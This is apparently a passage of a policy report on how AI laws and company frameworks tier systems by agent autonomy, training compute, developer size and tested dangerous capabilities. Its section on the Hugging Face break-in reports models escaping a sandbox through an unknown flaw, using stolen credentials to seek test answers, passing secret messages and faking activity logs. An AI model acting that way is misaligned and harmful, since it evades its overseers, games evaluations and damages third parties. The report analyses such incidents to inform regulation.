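Drivers can already switch between features of different levels during use. But a Level 2 feature stays at Level 2 even if the driver looks away, because Level 3 requires the maker to build a system that can watch the road without her. With an agent, however, a permission setting can remove the person without any change to the model or tools.

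Finally, AI agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, which rarely happens with driving. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another agent, so a Level 1 agent could take all its orders from a Level 5 agent, with no human directing either. Certifying each agent separately could then give a misleading picture of the whole system, even if every certificate were correct. Feng and colleagues do consider teams, but mainly to ask which combinations work well. They say that a team of Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might be hard to steer or audit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats delegation as a separate right, which at least makes the handover visible.

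### A coding agent changes level

When a programmer asked Claude Code to fix a bug, the product's original default settings required approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

This arrangement, in which the agent can plan the work but needs the programmer's permission for each step, is hard to place on Feng's scale. Level 4 is named "Approver", but a Level 4 agent requests approval only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Needing permission for every action is typical of Level 1, but a Level 1 user also does the planning. Level 2 is probably the best fit, since the programmer can also interrupt and do part of the job herself.

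She then switches to a mode that skips the permission prompts. The agent is now nearer Level 3 or 4. It doesn't meet the definition of Level 5, because she can still interrupt it and it can still ask her questions. But if she goes to lunch, nobody supervises it until she comes back.

Anthropic's "auto mode", introduced in March 2026, is also hard to assign a level. A separate program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. This program, rather than the user, does much of an approver's work. The programmer hears from the agent mainly when it meets an obstacle, which suggests Level 4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking her for approval, so its level can fall without anyone changing a setting.

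The product therefore has no single level. One could assign a level to each mode, as J3016 does with a car's features. A certificate for the whole product would have to state the highest level available, even for customers who never use that level.

In this example the programmer raised the level herself. But on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Programmers on these plans who had never changed a setting went from approving every command to approving very few. Company administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on these plans.

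Anthropic's earlier study of agents in use concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. That is a fair description, but a regulator needs to know who could have chosen differently. That is mainly the user if they turned off the approval prompts, but the company if they kept its default setting, as many people do.

### How closely people supervise

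Many users had stopped approving commands individually before the default changed. In Anthropic's figures from June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users had used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance.

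Users who did see prompts approved 97% of them. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they read plans more carefully than commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval having become a habit.

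The company had an interest in this result because it was about to change the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had less to lose than a programmer with a live database. Even so, the gap is very large. A rule that imposed lighter duties whenever a user approves each action would rely on a check that missed about six in seven dangerous commands in this experiment.

Users can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%, although the experienced users approved fewer actions individually. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong, or giving it harder jobs. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

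In other companies' products built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The true figures may be lower, because an Anthropic model classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement. Checking every step is harder in a long job, where errors also have more time to accumulate.

Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. Its evidence supports the case against requiring approval. But intervention requires products that people can stop, and Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 agents they examined. Four of the others, including Alibaba's MobileAgent and IBM's watsonx, could run autonomously with no documented stop control.

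### Autonomy in law and official guidance

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 ties duties to graded levels of autonomy. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but does not specify the levels. Under SB 53, human oversight matters only in determining what counts as a catastrophic risk.

China has an official L1 to L4 scale, but it grades the "intelligence" of consumer devices such as phones, televisions and smart glasses. Three government bodies published it in May 2026, according to SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products*. Leikeji reports that 66 products from 17 companies had qualified for L3 by July. Zhou (2026) reported in *涉及手机、电脑、电视等 人工智能终端智能化分级系列国标发布* that the industry ministry plans to use the standard in the year's trade-in scheme for consumer goods. Manufacturers would want to claim a higher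 level if it earned a subsidy, but would be tempted to claim a lower one if the scale imposed obligations.

China's guidelines on AI agents, issued on the same day, come closer to grading autonomy. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, they call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say even over decisions an agent makes alone. But the stricter measures, such as filing, testing and product recalls, depend on where an agent is used and what effects it could have. Agents for office work or entertainment are governed more by self-assessment and industry rules, however autonomous they are.

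Singapore also issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls it "bottom-up", in contrast to China's. The EU, Californian and Chinese texts alone therefore can't rule out that another government has attached duties to a graded scale.

The Chinese guidelines classify decisions instead of products, which suits an agent like Claude Code better than a single level would. The agent could read a file without authorisation but need it to publish code. Anthropic's auto mode already makes a similar distinction, since its checking program is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination. To send them, the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself. The guidelines do not specify which decisions belong in which class, so for now the companies that build and deploy agents make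 much of that choice.

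## Lines drawn by training compute and developer size

A company can change an agent's autonomy level by changing the agent's permission settings. It has less freedom to change a model's classification when a law bases it on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because that total follows from a few facts its engineers already know.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, engineers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

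C = 6ND

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

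A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Meta gave the training compute of Llama 3.1 as 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's line and below California's. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both lines.

The formula is easy to misapply. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24, well under the EU's line. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and put the model in the wrong tier.

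The formula also works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Generating the attempts takes extra operations, and a developer may not know beforehand how long the training will continue.

Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the time they ran. If 16,000 chips each manage 400 trillion operations a second, they need about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method and allow an error of 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

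A law must also specify which operations count. California includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it uses, or intends to use, enough compute itself to pass the line, so a small firm that makes minor changes to somebody else's frontier model doesn't become one.

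### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI brought the figure of 10^26 into American policy. It required companies to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results if a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

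No model was then known to have passed 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25. A few months earlier, leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that covered models more powerful than any yet released. The 10^26 line set roughly the same boundary numerically, so the government would leave existing products alone and watch the next generation.

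Under the order, the figure applied only until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions. Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before they were final. Legislators had already copied the number into SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It later appeared in California's SB 53, New York's law and the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026.

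In the EU, the argument was about whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for every "foundation model", its term for the large models on which other products rely. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed this and proposed codes of conduct for developers instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both developers, had lobbied against strict rules, arguing that they would hold back European companies.

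The deal of December 2023 used tiers as a compromise. All providers of general-purpose models would have some duties, but only providers of the most capable models would have the heavier ones. The Commission explained that a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would capture the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Parliament therefore got binding rules for the leading American developers, while European companies avoided the heavier duties for the time being.

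Both numbers reflect where the leading models stood in 2023, and neither came from tests showing that danger begins at that point. They differ tenfold mostly because the EU wanted to regulate the best models already on sale, while the White House wanted early notice of their successors.

### How Article 51 works

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission is supposed to evaluate these capabilities with suitable tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so the Commission does not have to test every large model first.

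The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line, or of learning that it will. Because a company usually plans its training run in advance, the two weeks can start before training is finished.

When the provider notifies the Commission, it may try to rebut the presumption, but it must show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that wasted much of a large training run on poor data and ended up with a mediocre model could submit benchmark results showing how far the model falls behind the leaders. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

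The second route is designation, the Commission's power to add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, however little compute it used. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost and energy use
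- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and ability to learn new tasks
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

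Article 51 is therefore more flexible than a fixed threshold of 10^25. A provider whose model is above the line can argue that it should be left out of the class, but must make that case itself. The Commission can also add a model below the line, but it first has to notice the model, gather evidence and justify its decision, so a model it doesn't know about will stay outside the class.

### A protein model below the line

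ESM3, a protein-design model, is a good test of designation by training compute. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, announced it in 2024 and reported using 1.07 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train it, about a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The company used ESM3 to produce a fluorescent protein only 58% identical to the nearest known one. Before training a smaller version for public release, its researchers removed data on viruses and certain toxins, which suggests that they took the risk of misuse seriously.

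Biden's order would have covered ESM3, since the model was about ten times over the threshold for models trained on biological data. Under the AI Act, the Commission would first have to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 predicts a protein's structure and function and also designs new proteins, which could count as distinct tasks, but all of them concern proteins. The criteria in the Commission's guidelines are training compute above 10^23 operations, which ESM3 exceeds, and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Under the guidelines, a large model that only transcribes speech or simulates the weather is too narrow to qualify.

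If ESM3 somehow passed that test, the annex would help the Commission, because it lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. The Commission would still have to argue that a model that cannot write ordinary text has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the best chatbots. The argument from impact is more promising, but it would be hard to make before any harm had occurred.

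Designation would therefore probably fail for ESM3, for a reason unrelated to compute. The power to designate suits a general model that reaches the frontier with unusually little training, rather than a narrow model that is dangerous in one field. Lowering the general line to 10^24 wouldn't help either. A separate line for biological models, as in Biden's order, deals with the problem more directly, but it only works for dangers the drafters have thought of, and it would also cover many harmless medical research tools.

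### Adding the developer's size

Compute thresholds can also apply to developers with little money. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then cost about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, within reach of a start-up with modest backing. American legislators have therefore added tests of the developer's size.

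The legislature raised the revenue line for the heavier duties in California's SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, excluded models below the compute line and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

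Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of a laboratory funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. Such a company would avoid California's heavier tier while it sold nothing, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. Once it began selling, the heavier duties could still apply late, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

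The FRONTIER Act measures both revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months and includes affiliates. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each model and report critical safety incidents |
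| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety continuously |

An earlier discussion draft used revenue alone, so a laboratory with no sales would have had no duties. The bill as introduced has no revenue test for the lowest tier, so such a laboratory would have to publish reports. But both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $4 billion and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier. Another that spent $1 billion and earned $60 million over the three years would be "large" and need an annual audit.

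Spending does matter when a firm has some sales. That rival would be in California's lower tier, because its revenue is far below $500 million a year. Conversely, an old industrial group that earned $3 billion a year and spent $600 million on AI over three years would be a large developer in California but not under the federal bill.

One way to close the gap is to let high spending qualify a firm by itself. In November 2026 California published recommendations for stronger AI laws, which a state agency drew up with outside experts (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, welcomed them and agreed that heavy investment in AI research should be enough to make a firm a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue (Governor of California's *What they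 are saying* (2026)).

A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several other signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and over 500 employees working on AI. Valuation and capital raised would identify a well-funded lab before it had spent much. But valuations change with investor sentiment, and a firm shouldn't have to track its share price to know whether it must have a safety plan.

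### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Some scholars would make the firm's size the main test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law should cover companies doing a great deal of frontier research, rather than individual models above a compute threshold. Such companies could be identified, for example, by how much they spend on that research.

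The case for regulating developers rather than individual models rests partly on the view that some risks belong to the company rather than to any one model. A company can lose control of a model that it uses only internally, let a rival steal its methods, or ignore warnings from its own staff. Better security and management would reduce all of these risks. Regulators supervise banks in a similar way, by examining how a bank is run as well as the loans it makes.

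The boundaries of a model are also becoming unclear, because developers keep training their models after release, build several products from one base, and pass requests between models of different sizes. Rules for models therefore have to define when a modified version counts as new. This is mostly unnecessary in rules for firms, because a company has the same duties whichever version it runs.

Regulators may also learn more from a firm's total spending than from its largest training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Most of that went to research and development, and only a minority of the research spending went to the final training of released models. A compute line applied to each model ignores most of the experiments that make up the rest, even though companies use them to learn how to build better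 models with fewer operations.

The weakness of the approach is that it can miss dangerous models from small firms. A company with 30 employees might adapt a powerful model with freely available parameters and remove its safeguards, while spending and earning little. A compute threshold would miss this company too, because the adaptation takes few operations, so neither test can replace rules on misuse or on the release of dangerous models. Spending is also an imprecise measure, since a cloud company could argue for years about which of its data centres are "AI-related".

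Most American laws and bills combine thresholds for training compute and developer size, which is sensible as long as the compute threshold still covers the firms at the frontier.

### Is compute still a good proxy?

Training compute is objective and available early. It has also been closely related to capability, since models trained with more of it have on average been better at predicting text and at most other tasks. Bommasani and colleagues wanted compute used only as a first filter, but they called it possibly the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

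Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a similarly limited use, in which a compute line should pick out models that deserve a closer look and tests should then determine what the developer has to do. The line can catch some harmless models, because they will pass the tests. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, since nobody may ever test it.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold is likely to miss the models that matter. Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

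The most measurable problem is algorithmic progress, the steady improvement in training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

If that rate continued, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have needed 10^26 / 2^(38/8), or about 4 × 10^24, by December 2026. At the slowest rate in the range, it would have needed 1.5 × 10^25, less than a sixth of the original compute, and at the fastest rate 5 × 10^23. These are rough extrapolations, and a method that predicts text with less compute may not help equally with every dangerous skill.

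Better training methods weaken a compute threshold less if the tier is meant to identify the leading developers, who can use those methods to go further instead of saving money. But if the tier is meant to catch models that could help someone make a weapon, the danger stays the same while the compute needed to reach it falls. Laws that use the word "frontier" tend to leave unclear which of these purposes they serve.

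Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, many models have worked through hard problems at length before answering, and they generally do better with more time. A user can also run hundreds of copies together. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, with some techniques, a developer could match a model trained with about ten times as much compute by using ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. A model trained just under the line could then perform like one well above it, at least for customers willing to pay.

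A regulator could instead count the compute used to run models, but this would be much harder to apply because the amount depends on the customer, changes daily and is unknown when a developer needs to decide what safeguards to build. Training compute remains the better early filter, but a legislator who relies on it has to set the threshold low enough to allow for what users may add later.

### Anthropic's disclosure

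In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, proposes lowering the line to 10^25.

If McCandlish is right, a line meant in 2023 to capture the next generation of models now misses much of what Anthropic, one of the leading companies, produces. California's law still applies to Anthropic, because one model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, but it need only cover their frontier models. The duties to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents also apply only to frontier models. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving other models but doesn't require it.

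Critics say Anthropic's proposals for regulation are self-serving. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture" by frightening people. A lower compute threshold could fit this account, because Anthropic already publishes long safety reports and would have little extra work, while smaller rivals would need to hire people to write theirs.

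The charge is weaker for this proposal than for some others. The proposal would bring most of Anthropic's own 2026 models inside the line, and the company volunteered a fact that outsiders would have struggled to establish. The harm to smaller rivals would depend on the rest of the law. If California lowered its compute line but kept the $500 million revenue test, a start-up that passed 10^25 would have only the lighter duties. If the legislature also removed the revenue test, the critics would have a much stronger case.

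The proposal can also be right even if it helps Anthropic. If a 2023 threshold were lowered to keep catching the same capabilities as algorithms improved, 10^25 would be within the range suggested by that progress, towards the lenient end. It would also match the EU's line. The main drawback is that it would cover many more models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10^25 by mid-2025, and some of them were probably well behind the frontier by the end of 2026. Covering them is acceptable if the first duties are light, but much harder to justify if every model above the line needs an expensive audit.

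### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

The most serious known failure of control at an American developer fell outside California's law, though not because of compute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

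The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their isolated environment to the internet. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

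SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident", and it recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

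OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but the third definition did not apply because it requires death or injury, and no one was reported hurt. The first definition has the same requirement. The second requires a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth is the closest. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could argue from the law's wording that the exclusion didn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking inside a closed environment, which isn't obviously the same as deceiving OpenAI. Even then, the state would have had to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

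At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local's account doesn't record which threshold he meant. He could in principle have meant compute, since OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the models involved. But the definition of an incident excluded the break-in regardless of the models' training compute, so lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would not have made it reportable.

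SB 1047 supports this reading. It used the same compute line as SB 53, with an added test of training cost, but defined a safety incident more broadly. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The narrower definition in SB 53 was partly a concession. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the changes made to address opposition included limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

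The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this gap, because its definition includes loss of control without requiring any injury. Compute would then matter much more, because the bill defines frontier models by the same 10^26 line. A developer could have to report an escape by a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not an identical escape by one trained with 9 × 10^25.

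## Tiers set by testing what a model can do

AI companies' own safety policies classify a model by its dangerous capabilities. Two equally capable models should therefore fall into the same class, however much compute each took to train. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published such policies and lists capability thresholds among the shared elements. Applying these thresholds takes far more judgement than adding up the operations used to train a model.

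### From threat to safeguard

To set a threshold, a company starts with a scenario in which a model helps to cause great harm. For example, a biology graduate might ask a chatbot for help making a known pathogen. The company's experts break the project into steps, such as obtaining materials and growing the organism, and ask where most graduates would fail. The company then sets the threshold at the level of capability a model would need to get them past those points. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its "critical capability levels" this way, as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path.

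Nobody can safely test whether a model would help start an epidemic, so testers use proxies such as virology questions or written plans graded by experts. They also have to try to bring out the model's full abilities, which is called elicitation, for example by giving it tools and more time to think. Otherwise they learn only what the model does by default, and a determined attacker might get more out of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Models may also behave differently when tested.

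Because a model can improve between full assessments, Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" that should trip before the model reaches the critical level. A model that trips it gets a closer examination. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the threshold.

Tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at proving that it has one. A model that fails basic virology questions can't guide a novice through difficult laboratory work, but one that answers them all might still be a poor guide. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. As models improve, companies run out of tests that the models fail, and the choice of tier depends more on people's opinions.

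By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the next threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

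The company's leaders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. A model that OpenAI rates "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

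Some safeguards limit what users can do. Classifiers, for example, are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Other safeguards protect the model's parameters from theft. Safeguards can also differ between customers using the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

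### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind published its framework in April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, but OpenAI was still using the framework's definitions in September.

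| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Gives actors with low to medium resources help that creates a material risk of significant harm |
| Biological weapons, higher threshold | Replaces scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon without one | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one without human help | Gives the same actors help that adds expected harm at a severe scale |
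| Cyberattack | None | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out a novel attack from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High: is like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automates the research | Substantially accelerates progress, or can fully automate any Google team that improves AI |

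OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds look alike but can put the same model in different tiers. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known, regulated pathogen with no human help, OpenAI would rate it Critical. The same model could cross Anthropic's lower threshold but not its higher one, which covers only novel weapons.

The definitions also compare the model with different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's higher threshold compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible, because a company that compared each model with its predecessor might find only small improvements each time and never conclude that a model had crossed a threshold.

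Competitors' models can still affect the safeguards a company uses. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic allows a similar argument but requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

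The difference is greatest for cyberattacks, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them. Even a model that OpenAI would place in its highest cyber class would cross no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, and Claude Fable 5 has classifiers to detect cyber use.

Thresholds for automated AI research rely on numbers more than those for other capabilities. Suppose AI takes over much of the research, and progress that once took a year now takes six months. Anthropic would probably count its threshold as crossed, as long as automation was a plausible cause and the trend pointed to further acceleration. OpenAI's speed criterion for its Critical threshold is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so a year's progress would have to take about ten weeks. Google DeepMind would have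 to decide whether doubling the pace of progress was "substantial".

Even Anthropic's figure is hard to apply, because someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, so it would not be crossed if AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere.

### What counts as "significant" help

Most of these definitions depend on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful", "material" or "severe". A model that raises a novice group's chance of making a weapon from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 has tripled that chance, which sounds significant, but the group will still almost certainly fail.

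Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" points to a calculation that could help. If 100 such groups tried in a decade, and a successful attack would kill a million people, the model would add

100 × 0.0002 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 expected deaths.

Most people would call that severe. With only one attempt, the figure would be 200. Nobody knows how many groups will try, and the change in their chances of success is almost as uncertain, so two careful experts could easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

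The companies have reasons for leaving the wording open. Anthropic says it cannot yet say in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A precise definition tied to today's tests might soon become useless, especially if models learn to pass those tests without gaining the dangerous skill.

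This is a good argument for revising the tests but a weaker one for leaving "significant" undefined. A company could state how large an increase in a novice's success it would tolerate and still change how it measures that increase. Outsiders could then dispute the figure. Anthropic used such figures in its first difficult decision about biology.

### The first precautionary decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not used before. These included tighter security for the model's parameters and classifiers aimed at biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, though it had not confirmed this.

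Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists ten kinds of test, including virology questions, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and probing by experts. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%.

Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, and that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The result was just inside the acceptable range, but the groups were small and the margins of error wide, so the true figure could easily have been outside it. Treating the model as dangerous was reasonable, since doing so by mistake would mainly waste effort on protections and block some questions from legitimate biologists.

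OpenAI used similar reasoning. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described how it was strengthening its safeguards. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer. This was the first product it treated as High in biology, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since said it treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it, even without direct evidence.

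### A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber class

OpenAI had more direct evidence about the cyber skills of GPT-6 Astra, but still had to interpret an unclear definition. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training.

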